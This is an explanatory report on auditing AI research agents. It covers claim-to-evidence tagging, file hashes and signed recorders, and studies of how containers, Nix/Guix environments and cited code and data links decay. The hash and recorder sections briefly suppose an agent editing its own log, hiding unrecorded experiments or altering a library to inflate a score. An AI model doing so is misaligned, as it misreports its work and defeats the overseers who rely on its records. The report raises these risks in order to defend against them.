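Even with a perfect trace, a reader who doubts one sentence has to find the relevant step among the 104 turns of the Gemma run. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that readers have to do this work because ordinary logs list the searches, sources and code without connecting them to particular claims. They propose judging research agents on four measures: how many claims link to evidence, whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort a check takes.

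Meng and colleagues built a working system around a similar idea. Their standard, Chain-of-Evidence, requires every claim to be traceable through recorded steps to a source. A numerical claim must trace back to a recorded output, such as a line in a log, and a claim about the method must trace back to the code that implements it. A citation must refer to a real publication that fits the description, and a conclusion must follow from other claims that have their own evidence.

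ScientistOne, the research system built to meet this standard, adds the links between claims and evidence before it writes the paper. It first drafts a summary in which every factual claim has a tag naming a log line, score file, citation or side experiment. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score is right. A language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and the system drops or softens unsupported claims. It then writes the paper, tags the sentences again, and rechecks them.

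The checker found 639 numerical claims in 15 papers and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to the log. At most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches. Most of the others were checker errors, such as treating "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. But the test is lenient. It accepts any number within 5% of the logged one and searches up to three lines either side of the tagged line, so a paper could report 39% for Gemma and pass.

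When Meng and colleagues also reran the submitted programs, all 12 of the ScientistOne scores they could test matched the reported values, compared with 5 to 11 of 12 for each of the other four systems. The described method matched the code in 14 of 15 ScientistOne papers. The exception described a search guided by a language model, but the code never called one. The same team wrote the standard, built the top-ranked ScientistOne and adapted the other systems to unfamiliar tasks, so the ranking deserves less weight than ScientistOne's own match rates.

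ScientistOne deletes the tags from the finished paper, so later auditors who have only the published version won't have the links. A team using such a system should also archive the tagged draft.

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited their own system, XCIENTIST, and three others on three research tasks, with the same audit budget for each. They checked whether the cited sources supported the idea, whether the code that ran was the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. Their counts for the three other systems add up to 344 checks, of which 14 found a definite mismatch and 172, or half, could not be settled. For XCIENTIST, 3 of 362 checks found a mismatch and 26 could not be settled. This hints that good links help, although the team was again auditing its own product. Missing records left far more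 claims in doubt than proven errors did, and better record-keeping can fix that without making the agent better at science.

### One claim from the paper to the log

A complete record also needs a way to show that its files are the original ones, such as a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, gives a 64-character code, and any change to the file gives a different one. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

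The example below traces the 37.3% figure from the Gemma run, using ScientistOne's tag format. The paper's sentence, the line numbers, the hashes and some of the file names are invented because the run's published summary does not include them.

| Link in the chain | Entry | File | Start of SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "The trained model solves 37.3% of the problems." | tagged_draft.tex | 5e0b91c4 |
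| Tag | source: "experimental_log.md:212" | tagged_draft.tex | 5e0b91c4 |
| Log line 212 | evaluate.py finished, 56 of 150 correct | experimental_log.md | a41f7d02 |
| Scorer's replies | 150 answers, each marked pass or fail | answers.jsonl | 09c3e6b8 |
| Scoring program | The version that ran | evaluate.py | d7725f1a |
| Trained model | The weights that gave the answers | model.safetensors | 3b8ec940 |
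| Training code | The version that ran, with its seed | train.py | f2610a7e |
| Training data | The exercises left after filtering | train_data.jsonl | 86d41c5f |
| Environment | Every installed package and its version | requirements.lock | c09a73e2 |
| Other runs | Lines 96 and 171: one timed out at 38%, one scored 28.7% | experimental_log.md | a41f7d02 |

An auditor starts by recalculating the log's hash and comparing it with the one in the record. Line 212 gives 56 correct answers out of 150, which is 37.3%. The auditor can then count the passes in the scorer's replies and run evaluate.py on the saved answers. Only the next step, having the model answer the problems again, needs the weights, a suitable graphics processor and a working environment. If the environment no longer installs in 2030, the auditor can still do all the earlier checks.

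A few teams already publish packages of this kind. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) provides the complete folder of its example run in Zenodo, a public research archive. According to the paper, the folder includes the input, a frozen list of claims, raw tool outputs, an event log, the scripts and a list of SHA-256 hashes.

### What a hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file's contents are the same as when somebody calculated the hash. This is useful even if nobody is cheating, for example when an agent fixes a bug and redraws a chart but the text still describes the old chart. The K-Dense assistant compares hashes to catch this, and marks each cited file as current, stale or unverified.

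A matching hash can show only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. If the K-Dense assistant hands a task to a helper agent, it hashes the helper's files when it collects them, which may be some time after the helper wrote them. As Brueckner and colleagues point out, a later match then shows only that the files haven't changed since collection.

A hash also cannot show that the contents are true. If evaluate.py marked wrong answers as correct, the log would contain a false score, but its hash would still match. The 25 consistent errors that Dong planted would all pass a hash check.

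No one can recover a file from its hash. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) replaces prompts and replies with their hashes in its public logs to protect authors' anonymity during peer review. An auditor can use a hash to confirm a prompt that somebody supplies, but the hash is nearly useless if the prompt itself is lost, so somebody has to keep the full text, privately if necessary.

Someone who can edit both a file and the list of hashes can change the file and update its hash to match. A hash chain makes this harder by including in each log entry the hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. A forger could still rebuild the whole chain, but a copy of the latest hash, stored where the forger can't change it, would reveal the forgery. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that adds three protections and distinguishes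 what each one proves. A digital signature shows which key signed the record, a timestamp from an outside service shows that the record existed by a certain time, and an entry in an append-only log makes later removal detectable. None of them shows that the signed record was accurate.

It also matters who writes the record. The K-Dense assistant builds its log by watching the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log. However, the log sits in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with the user's permissions, so the operating system would presumably not stop it from altering the log. A recorder on a separate machine would be safer.

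Completeness is the hardest thing to prove about a record. The K-Dense log does not yet include library versions or seeds, and it leaves out work sent to rented cloud machines. It marks files larger than 512 megabytes as unhashed instead of hashing them. Gemma's weights take up about eight gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the log could not confirm that a stored model was the one that scored 37.3%. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue if the recorder fails, which protects the experiment but can leave a gap in the record.

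If an agent ran twenty experiments and the recorder captured one, every hash in the archive would still match. An auditor who suspects this needs a source outside the record, such as the model provider's bill or the computing cluster's job list, to check whether the project used more computing than the recorded runs required.

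## Preserving the software environment

Even with a perfect record of the version of every library train.py used in the Gemma run, an auditor would still have to obtain those versions years later and get them to run together. A team can prepare by keeping the finished container image, by keeping only the Dockerfile and rebuilding the image when needed, or by specifying the environment more strictly with a tool such as Nix or Guix.

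### What each option stores

A container image is a stack of read-only layers. Each instruction in the Dockerfile can add a layer with the files it created or changed. The image does not include a kernel, the part of the operating system that manages memory, files and hardware, so a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. Most images also work on only one type of processor because they contain compiled programs.

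A Dockerfile takes up much less space than the image built from it, but building it twice can produce different images, because Docker downloads most of the software during the build. The first line usually names a base image by a tag such as "python:3.13-slim", and the publisher can later move that tag to a newer image. Naming the base image by its hash prevents this, but the packages that later lines install can still change.

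Nix and Guix are functional package managers, which treat a build as a mathematical function with the source code, compiler, libraries and settings as its inputs and the finished package as its output. Malka and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the Nix recipe for nano, a small text editor. The recipe gives the address and hash of nano's source code, the library it needs and a few settings. Nix turns the recipe into a derivation, a file that identifies every input exactly, including the inputs' own inputs. It then builds nano in a sandbox that hides any software the derivation doesn't list, so a forgotten dependency should cause an error during the first build rather than years later. Nix puts the result in a folder whose name includes a hash of the inputs, so old and new versions can exist side by side.

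Compiling everything from source takes a long time, so Nix first checks whether a binary cache, an online store of prebuilt packages, already has the result.

Courtès, Sample and colleagues explain in *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) that users of the package manager Guix can save the exact state of all the package definitions and later recreate the environment with one command, `guix time-machine`. Each definition includes a hash of the source code. If the original site closes, Guix can get a copy from anywhere else and use the hash to check that it is the same code.

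| What the team keeps | What it contains | What must still be available later | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | The finished files | A compatible kernel and processor, and anything the program downloads when it runs | Whether the program still runs |
| Dockerfile | Build instructions | The base image and every package server | What the team meant to install |
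| Nix or Guix recipe | Exact versions and hashes of all the inputs | The source code or a cache of finished packages, and a compatible kernel and processor | How to build every component from source |

### Rebuilding from a Dockerfile

Many researchers treat an image and its Dockerfile as interchangeable. Malka and colleagues reviewed the literature for their Docker study and found some papers saying that sharing either one "guarantees" the same environment, and others warning that a rebuild will probably differ. They found very little evidence for the favourable claims, so they tested them.

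Researchers used logs from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, to select 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. They excluded builds that needed secret credentials or preparatory steps that they could not repeat. When they ran each build again in a fresh virtual machine less than two years later, 1,462 (28%) failed. Missing base images caused only 43 of these failures. Two earlier studies had found failure rates of 34% and 55%, but nobody knew whether the Dockerfiles in those samples had ever worked.

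A build that succeeds may still install different software than the original did. To check for this, Malka and colleagues needed the original images, but of the 3,620 whose upload locations they knew, they could download only 1,541. They had successfully rebuilt 1,116 of these, and for 1,096 of those a scanning tool could list the packages in both the original and the rebuild.

| How closely the rebuilt image matched the original | Images | Share of 1,096 |
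|---|---|---|
| Same packages in exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |
| Same packages, ignoring small updates (such as 2.4.1 to 2.4.7) | 271 | 25% |
| Same packages, ignoring all but major updates (such as 2.4 to 3.0) | 406 | 37% |
| Same packages in any version | 573 | 52% |

Most of the changes were small. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had a different version, but fewer than 3% differed by more than a small update. Only four images had the same contents in every file. Malka and colleagues compared the packages without running the projects' software, so they didn't measure how often a result would have changed. Their comparison counts a new version of a text editor as well as a new version of the library that generates Gemma's answers, though only the library could change the 37.3%.

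Changes like these can begin almost immediately. For *Longitudinal Study of Software Environments Produced by Dockerfiles from Research Artifacts* (2025), Guilloteau, Waehren and Ciorba took five artifacts from Euro-Par, a parallel computing conference, and rebuilt their Dockerfiles every month. Between October 2024 and July 2025, 12% to 28% of the packages changed in the three environments they describe in detail, though five artifacts are too few to give a general rate. The first changes appeared within a month, about as long as artifact evaluation takes, so a paper's authors and reviewers may already be testing different software.

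The usual advice is to pin versions, start from an official base image and leave out unnecessary packages. Malka and colleagues tested whether Dockerfiles that followed such rules lasted better. The rules explained about 5% of the variation in whether a build finished, 12% in how many packages kept their exact version, and 27% in how many files stayed the same. Some pinning rules seemed to make the results slightly worse, which suggests that the analysis missed other influences, such as changes to the base image. The rules may also have had little effect because they cover only the packages that a Dockerfile names, and these can bring in many others, as the agent-written projects showed.

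Experts' Dockerfiles did better. Docker's official images have a reputation for quality, and 106 of 121 official Dockerfiles from October 2023 still built (88%). The official images may also be easier to build for other reasons. Pinning takes so little effort that it is still worth doing, but a team that keeps only a Dockerfile should expect a substantial risk of failure within two years, even if the Dockerfile is good.

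Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, reports figures that look much worse but do not measure decay. Of 2,000 sampled GitHub projects that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024, only 1,123 (56.1%) produced an image, and only 30 of those (2.7%) were bitwise reproducible. Solarin had no record of whether the Dockerfiles had ever worked, so some of those that failed may have been broken from the start. The failures also include projects that the test system could not download or that ran out of time.

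The 2.7% comes from building each image twice on the same system and comparing the results. Almost no time passed between the two builds, so most of the differences came from the build process itself, such as an installer that may write the current time into a log. Setting all timestamps to a fixed value made another 209 images identical, but 884 still differed. Among the images whose differences Solarin examined, 43% had different system logs, 37% had different caches or databases, and 20% had different compiled files. A different log rarely affects what a program does, so the study is more useful for judging whether an auditor can confirm an image's origin by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Even with the improved settings, this worked for only about a fifth of the images that built.

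### Apps that had already passed a test

To measure decay, researchers need software that once worked and gave the same output every time. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, provides a large supply. It builds apps from source code and keeps public records of whether a separate build gave an identical file. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from September 2018 to February 2026 that had passed this check. They succeeded with 15,831 (83.7%), and 94% of those, or about 79% of the full sample, were bitwise identical to the originals.

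In the earlier check, every app had built successfully from its published source and instructions, so the failures cannot be due to source or instructions that never worked. Every app had also produced identical bits in two separate builds, so randomness in the build process is unlikely to explain a mismatch. In most cases, something outside the source code and instructions must have changed. The Docker study also started from builds that had worked, but it was not known whether a second build on the same day would have matched.

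Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failed builds, and in another 10% the app's own source code had disappeared. Nanni and colleagues sorted the failures by searching the logs for typical error messages and did not formally check the results, so these percentages are approximate. The order is probably right, because the gap between the two largest causes is so wide. Older versions failed more often. According to Nanni and colleagues, going back five years halves the number of once-reproducible apps that anyone can still test.

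When an app did build, it nearly always matched, so decay in this sample usually produced an error message rather than a silent change of versions. The sample may be unusual, because an app that fetches the newest versions of its dependencies is less likely to have passed F-Droid's original check. A few apps did change silently. For example, the note-taking app Joplin probably picked up a different version of a library for handling compressed files, and two other apps differed because of the Java compiler version.

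An ordinary auditor would probably have rebuilt fewer than 83.7%. F-Droid did not record which environment it had used for each app, so the team inferred it from the app's publication date. F-Droid had used four releases of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, over the period. The team recreated all four, worked around expired certificates, and modified old versions of F-Droid's software to read newer data files. Inferring the release from the date sometimes gave the wrong one. When the team chose the release by hand for 34 apps that had failed to build, 20 built. F-Droid could have prevented this guesswork by recording the release used for each app.

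### When a stored image still needs the internet

Missing downloads cause many failures, but a stored image with everything already installed can fail too. Zhu and Rubio-González tested this kind of image in *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, using BugSwarm, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects used to test tools for finding and repairing bugs. Each bug comes in its own Docker image, with the faulty code, the corrected code, the original environment and a script that builds and tests both versions. They ran 1,795 of these images 36 times over 13 months and counted an image as broken if its test results no longer matched the original log. Of these, 1,124 images (62.6%) broke at least once, and 275 broke more than once.

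The images failed because their scripts still downloaded dependencies on every run. The researchers found 11 causes and wrote fixes for ten. The most common fix (24.8% of the total) was for servers that no longer accepted an outdated version of the protocol that encrypts web connections. Another 23.0% removed links to unofficial package collections that had closed, 13.3% updated the address of an old Ubuntu release, and 11.5% switched downloads from unencrypted to encrypted connections. In several of these cases, the file still existed but the old program could no longer reach it.

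Breakages also came in bursts. The median number of newly broken images between two tests was 14, but the highest was 379. A change at one widely used server can break hundreds of images on the same day.

Zhu and Rubio-González then copied the downloaded dependencies into 1,700 of the images, which made them only 5.1% larger on average. In each of 20 further tests over eight months, 82% to 87% of these images worked. The rest mostly failed because they fetched something that the copying had missed. When the researchers disconnected the images from the internet, only 920 of the 1,700 worked. After a few more repairs, 1,257 did, and at least 95% of those worked in every later test. That percentage excludes the 443 images that never worked offline, so it somewhat overstates the method's success. The few remaining failures that the researchers examined were timeouts.

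A comparison of two other bug collections supports keeping copies of dependencies. Defects4J stores the packages its projects need on its own server, and 96.9% of its 864 bugs still reproduced in July 2022. GrowingBugs uses the same software, but its maintainers did not add the packages for their new bugs to that server, and 29.8% of its 570 bugs reproduced 15 months after their creation. Storage may not explain the whole gap, because people selected the Defects4J bugs by hand, whereas a program collected those in GrowingBugs.

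Running an experiment with the network disconnected is an easy way to find files missing from its stored image. For example, if evaluate.py downloads the HumanEval problems each time it starts, the image will seem complete until the download address stops working. An offline run on the first day would expose the missing file while the team could still get it.

### How well Nix and Guix hold up

Malka and colleagues (2024) recreated the derivations for about seven million packages from 200 versions of the Nix collection, and 99.99% led to the same output folders as the originals. They also rebuilt 14,461 packages from 2017, of which nine failed. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) covers 1.32 million builds from 29 versions of the collection between 2015 and 2024. In 28 of those versions, between 99.34% and 99.95% of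 the packages still built.

The exception was a version from July 2015, in which only 67% did. More than 5,000 packages failed with the same crash in make, a program that runs the steps of a build. The likely cause was a change in Nix's sandbox that stopped make from reading some information about the terminal. A later version of the collection already included a fix, made before anyone had seen the crash. An update to a preservation tool can therefore break old work.

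Bitwise reproducibility was less common, but it rose from 35% of packages in 2015 to 93% in 2024. Builds from identical inputs can still differ if a compiler or packaging tool adds dates or random values to its output. By 2024, Haskell packages made up 70% of those that were not bitwise reproducible, because the Haskell compiler does not always produce identical files.

These high rates depend heavily on the binary cache. Malka and colleagues downloaded each package's source code and prebuilt dependencies from it, then rebuilt only the package itself. They estimated that if the dependencies had to be built too, only 11 of the 29 versions would still have a build rate above 90%. In the other 18, an average of 35.6% of packages would fail because a dependency had failed. Eight packages caused more than half of these failures. The problem is partly avoidable, because 54.3% of these failures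 started with a build that worked when the researchers tried it again.

Even this estimate assumes that all the source code is still available. Nix achieved its results with both precise recipes and a public store that has kept its files for a decade, so they don't show how well the recipes would work alone. The gap between Nix's 99% and F-Droid's 84% reflects both better recipes and better storage.

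The store may not keep everything forever. Malka and colleagues thank its operators for their "no expiry" policy but mention discussions about deleting old files. According to a thread on the Nix forum, *Garbage collecting cache.nixos.org*, storage costs have outgrown the free credits Amazon provides. A team that uses Nix should therefore save its own copies of the packages it needs.

Guix's developers have concentrated on keeping the source code available. If a download fails, Guix looks for the code in Software Heritage, a public archive that aims to preserve all published source code. Many projects publish their code as a single compressed file, but Software Heritage unpacks these files and keeps only the contents. Packing the same contents again usually gives a slightly different file, which fails Guix's hash check. Courtès and colleagues wrote a program called Disarchive that records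 how the original was packed, so that Guix can rebuild it exactly. This worked for 97.3% of the 41,521 compressed source files they tested.

Guix has two limits that matter for AI experiments. First, it can install only software that somebody has written a package definition for. In 2024 its collection had almost 30,000 packages, but an agent may well choose a library that is not among them. Second, the archiving work covers only free and open-source software. Much of Nvidia's software for graphics processors is proprietary, so a run like Gemma's would need files that Software Heritage cannot supply.

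### What stays outside the environment

Nix holds nearly everything about a build constant except the machine and the date, so its failures show how much these two matter. Malka and colleagues manually examined the failed builds in five versions of the Nix package collection. In 179 cases, the package failed to build on every attempt, even though its recorded environment was the same as before. Most of the failures occurred during a package's own tests.

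The date caused the most failures, 44. Some tests used a certificate that had since expired, and one expected the current year in a copyright notice. Permission problems caused 40, probably because of changes to the sandbox. The kernel caused 24. Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, failed to build because its setup script recognised only two old series of Linux kernels.

Differences between processors caused 18 failures, even though all the machines used the same general type of chip. One test failed because a calculation gave 0.9272952180016122 instead of 0.9272952180016123, but it passed on an older machine. A few packages failed because they depended on a machine-learning library that used instructions missing from an older processor. Training a model repeats calculations billions of times, which can amplify tiny numerical differences. Graphics processors and their drivers add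 further differences.

A container has the same weaknesses because it uses the host machine's kernel, clock and processor. A virtual machine image includes its own kernel but still depends on the host's clock and processor. A team can only record the date and the processor it used, so that a later auditor can set the clock back or look for a similar machine.

| What changes | Example | Effect on an image that runs offline | Effect on a Nix or Guix recipe |
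|---|---|---|---|
| A server removes a file | Most of the F-Droid failures | None | The build fails unless a cache or archive has a copy |
| A newer version replaces an old one | Most of the rebuilt Docker images | None | None, because the recipe names the exact version |
| A server rejects old connections | The most common BugSwarm failure | None | Small, because any copy with the right hash will do |
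| A date passes | An expired certificate | The program may fail if it checks the date | The build or its tests may fail |
| The kernel is newer | Valgrind's setup script | The program may fail or behave differently | The build may fail too |
| The processor is different | A changed final digit | The program may fail or give a slightly different result | The build may fail too |

### Why keep a recipe if the image runs?

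Someone who only wants to re-execute the code has little reason to rebuild a stored image that still gives the original result. An image that has passed an offline test needs fewer outside services than any build recipe, and the BugSwarm results suggest that it will probably still work several months later. No study has followed offline images long enough to show whether they will still work after ten years.

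But the image has to survive first, and more than half of the uploaded images in the Docker study had disappeared. Many projects routinely delete old images, so this figure doesn't measure how often images are lost when someone meant to preserve them. Still, when Guilloteau and colleagues looked at research artifacts from five computing conferences in 2023, they found that few of those with container images had them in long-term storage.

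An image is also hard to inspect. An auditor can open it and read evaluate.py, but most of the libraries are compiled files that people cannot easily read. If an agent had altered a library to inflate its score, the image would reproduce the inflated score. *Paper on reproducible Docker images* (Courtès, 2026) argues that there is no way to verify that a Docker image came from its supposed Dockerfile. In an example from Solarin, a rebuild of the official image for the Go programming language from its published Dockerfile differed from the official version in two of five layers. The differences seemed to be harmless timestamps, but somebody had to examine the files to determine that.

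A third reason to keep the recipe is that auditors often need to change part of the software environment. For example, an auditor who suspects a bug in the library that generated Gemma's answers could test this by replacing only that library and scoring the model again. This takes a small edit to a good recipe but is awkward in an image with undocumented contents. A recipe may also let the auditor build the software for a different type of processor if the original type is no longer available.

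Size is a weaker objection to images. It matters for a registry with millions of them, but the image for a single important experiment may be no larger than the model weights the team has to store anyway.

A team can keep both an image and a recipe. Nix and Guix can both produce images that Docker can run, and Guix can save the instructions for rebuilding an image inside the image itself. Building an image from a Nix or Guix recipe is the best option if all the software is available in one of the two collections. Otherwise, a team can keep the built Docker image with its Dockerfile, a complete lock file, and copies of the packages and source code that the build downloaded. The team should also record the kernel, driver and processor, then run the scoring program from the stored image with the network disconnected. If the score is at or near 37.3%, the remaining risks come mainly from the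 hardware, the kernel and the date.

The failure rates above may not apply to the Gemma run. They come from Android apps, Java projects and general software, mostly written by human programmers, and none of the studies tested whether a long training run on a graphics processor still gave the same result. The causes of failure probably do apply, because agents install packages from the same servers that people use.

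## Depositing code and data where they can still be found

An auditor can't use a container image they can't find, even if it runs offline. Sending copies on request tends to fail, though it would be the simplest plan for the Gemma team, which could keep everything on its own machines. *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE* (Federer, 2022) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 44% of requests to authors produced the data. Researchers change jobs and email addresses, and they lose track of files. A public deposit doesn't depend on anyone answering an email, but the organizations that usually host deposits make very different promises.

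### What each place promises

| Place | What it promises | How the material can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Project or personal website | Nothing beyond the owner's intentions | The domain expires, the server changes or the person leaves |
| Code host, such as GitHub | Access while the company runs the service and the owner keeps the project public | The owner deletes or hides the project, or the host closes |
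| Data repository that issues DOIs, such as Zenodo | Long-term storage, and an identifier that should keep working if the files move | The repository closes, or its staff don't update the address |
| Software Heritage | Long-term storage of public source code and its history | The archive never collected the project, or collected it too early |
| Web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine | Copies of the web pages that its software happened to visit | The software missed some pages or couldn't display them |

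A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent name for a paper or dataset that leads to wherever its custodian currently keeps it.

Researchers rely heavily on code hosts. Links from two large collections of papers to four of these hosts rose from 160 in 2007 to 76,746 in 2021, according to *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025). Escamilla, Klein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cited But Not Archived* that long-term preservation is not a priority for these services. Two hosts, Gitorious and Google Code, have already closed, and links to them in papers no longer lead to the cited material. Google left a read-only copy of Google Code's projects online, according to Calano, Weigle and Nelson (2025) in *GitHub Repository Complexity Leads to Diminished Web Archive Availability*. Code can therefore remain available after its original link breaks, but readers have to know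 where else to look for it.

### Dead links and changed pages

*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) was the first large-scale measurement of link rot in research papers. It covered articles published between 1997 and 2012 from arXiv (preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science), the publisher Elsevier, and PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical papers). The articles contained about 1.06 million links to ordinary web content such as project pages, software and blogs. A program requested each address and followed any redirects. The team counted a link as dead if the program didn't end up with a successful reply, and retried dead links two weeks later to rule out temporary faults.

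Klein and Van de Sompel (2015) report in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* that, for papers from 2012, 13% of links were dead in the arXiv collection, 22% in Elsevier's and 14% in PubMed Central. For papers from 2005, the figures were 18%, 41% and 36%.

The study's best-known result is that one article in five suffers from "reference rot". This includes articles with dead links, but also articles whose links all work if at least one linked page had no web archive copy made within 14 days of publication, because the team could not confirm what that page had originally contained.

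In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) returned to the same links to find out how often a working link leads to changed content. They searched 19 web archives for the last copy of each page before the citing paper came out and the first copy after. If the two copies had identical text, the researchers treated it as what the author had cited. This gave them a reliable original for 313,591 links, about 30% of the total. When they looked up the live pages in August 2015, about 21% no longer loaded. Of the 241,091 pages they could compare, 76% had changed.

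Any difference in the text counted as a change, even though many differences are harmless. The most frequently cited address was the home page of the R programming language, which readers expect to change. By a looser standard, about 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 still scored above 80 out of 100 for similarity to the original three years later. But the method also left out pages that had changed around the time of publication, which may be the most likely to change again. The 76% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a reader would be misled, and it could be too high or too low.

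### Code that its owner can delete

Links to code hosts break less often. Escamilla and colleagues tested links to GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge from 2.6 million papers in arXiv and PubMed Central, and 6.0% of the distinct addresses no longer worked. The rate was 5.2% for GitHub and 24% for Bitbucket. They counted a link as broken if the owner had made the project private, because readers can't open it. The rates are lower than in the 2014 study partly because the links are newer and most lead to GitHub, a large company that is still in business.

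*Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) compares hosts for artifacts published between 2017 and 2022. Links had failed for 32.6% of artifacts on temporary file-sharing drives, 11.8% on personal home pages, 7.1% on artifact platforms such as Zenodo, and 6.4% on GitHub. Older artifacts had disappeared much more often than newer ones, so the small gap between GitHub and the artifact platforms may only reflect the artifacts' ages. On GitHub, a link broke only if the researchers had deleted or hidden the project.

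Neither study tested for content drift, although code projects change often. An ordinary GitHub link shows the newest version. If the Gemma team fixes a bug in train.py after publication, the link still works but shows code that didn't produce the 37.3%. A link to a particular commit avoids this, but it still breaks if the owner deletes the project.

### What archives keep after a deletion

An auditor who finds a dead GitHub link can look for the code in Software Heritage or a web archive. Escamilla and colleagues found that Software Heritage had a copy of 68% of the cited projects and that web archives had a copy of 81% of the cited addresses. About a third of the projects that had disappeared from their hosts (932 of 2,823) were in neither.

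The 81% gives too hopeful an impression, because a web archive may hold only a project's front page. Calano and colleagues sampled 12,110 project home pages, 10,000 of them on GitHub, and found copies of about 90% in the Wayback Machine. For the GitHub projects, the archive had saved an average of 4.7% of the source files, and about 65% of the projects had no archived source files.

GitHub shows every file on a separate page, and the program that collects pages for the archive rarely goes more than one click beyond a project's home page. Across all the projects, the archive held 14.9% of the files that the home page linked to directly. Among projects with at least one archived file, it held 42% of those files, 6% of the files one folder down and 2.4% of those two folders down. The average project had about 505 files, and one missing file can stop a program from running. The archive had complete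 copies of only 94 projects, of which 17 contained source code and the rest held things like documents and images.

Since about 2020, GitLab and Bitbucket have used scripts to load much of each page after it opens, so the archive often saved an empty frame without the list of files.

Software Heritage avoids these problems because it copies the files and their history directly. But it does not keep the discussion pages where users report bugs, so an auditor may also need a web archive, which may hold the only copy of a warning that the code was faulty.

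An archive may also copy a project too late. For cited projects that Software Heritage collected only after the paper appeared, the median delay was 360 days, which excludes projects it never collected. The longest delay fell from 78 months for papers published in July 2016 to 9 months for those published in April 2022. Escamilla and colleagues call this promising, but both periods end in January 2023, so the longest delay probably fell only because the newer papers had been out for less time.

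For another 7,440 projects, the latest copy was older than the paper, by 253 days on average, so it may lack the code behind the final results. An author can prevent both problems with Software Heritage's "Save Code Now" feature, which requests a copy of a project immediately. An agent could make the same request at the end of every run.

### Data links with and without a DOI

*Measuring data rot* (Briney, 2024) tested 2,166 links to data from papers by researchers at the California Institute of Technology. In May 2023, 5.4% of the links no longer worked. The failure rate was 1.7% for DOIs and 5.9% for ordinary web addresses. About four fifths of the papers were from 2020 to 2022, so most of the links had not had long to fail.

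Briney also estimated that availability falls by 2.6% each year after publication, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.0%. Briney describes this as a fall in the odds that data is available, but the raw figures better fit a fall in the share of working links. At that rate, about 15% of links would fail within six years, and Briney found losses of about 10% to 21% for papers five to seven years old. The estimate comes from one university and doesn't include content drift.

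Federer also found that data from papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* were easier to retrieve through DOIs than through web addresses. In June 2021, a program tested links from papers published between 2014 and 2016 and could open 90% of the DOIs and 75% of the web addresses. Federer then searched by hand for the data behind 350 links of each type that the program had marked as available, and found them for 98% of the DOIs and 78% of the web addresses. Since these links had already passed one test, the overall success rates were probably nearer 88% and 59%. Some of the failures were unrelated to decay, because authors had given only the home page of a large database, without enough detail to find their data in it.

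The studies don't show that a DOI by itself keeps data available. Repositories that issue DOIs usually also have staff and a policy of keeping files, and the people who use them may already be more careful. The distinction hardly matters to an author, because depositing data in such a repository provides both a DOI and long-term maintenance.

### When the repository closes

Repositories can close too. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2025) combined three registries into a list of 3,751 European repositories, most run by universities or other research institutions. In June 2025, 824 of the repositories (22%) were "dead", meaning that the home address no longer worked. In 751 of these cases, the domain name itself no longer existed.

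Some dead repositories were "zombies", whose institutions had moved the content to a new address, often with new software, without properly redirecting the old links. The files may still exist, but a reader with an old link gets an error and has no reason to look elsewhere. Another 148 repositories redirected visitors from the old home page but not the programs that collect their records. The study counted these as alive, although links to individual files may well have broken. The 22% therefore overstates how much content has vanished and may understate how many links have failed.

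Macgregor and Davidson calculate from their result that 1.07% of repositories were lost each year over 23 years. Their formula treats all 3,751 as if they had existed from the start, but many opened later and had fewer years in which to fail, so the real yearly risk is probably higher. They also cite a 2023 study by Strecker and colleagues, which found that 6.2% of the research data repositories in an international registry had closed.

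Dead repositories continue to attract citations. Macgregor and Davidson found 12,040 works that cited content in dead repositories. Of the 10,375 with usable dates, 2,801 (27%, though the paper gives 37%) were published after the repository died. The citing authors may have copied the links from reference-management software without opening them. A team choosing where to deposit its code and data should therefore look for secure funding and a written plan for what happens to the files if the repository closes.

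### Why these rates have no useful average

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as a loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Links to general web pages in papers from 1997 to 2012 | No successful reply | 13% to 22% for 2012 papers |
| Jones and colleagues | Live pages with a reliable earlier copy | Any change in the text | 76% |
| Escamilla and colleagues | Addresses on four code hosts | No public page | 6.0% |
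| Calano and colleagues | Source files in GitHub projects | No copy in the Wayback Machine | 95% on average |
| Briney | Data links from one university | Nothing loads | 5.4% overall, 2.6% a year |
| Federer | Data links that had passed an automated test | A person can't find the data | 22% of web addresses, 2% of DOIs |
| Macgregor and Davidson | European repositories | The home address fails | 22% overall, 1.07% a year |

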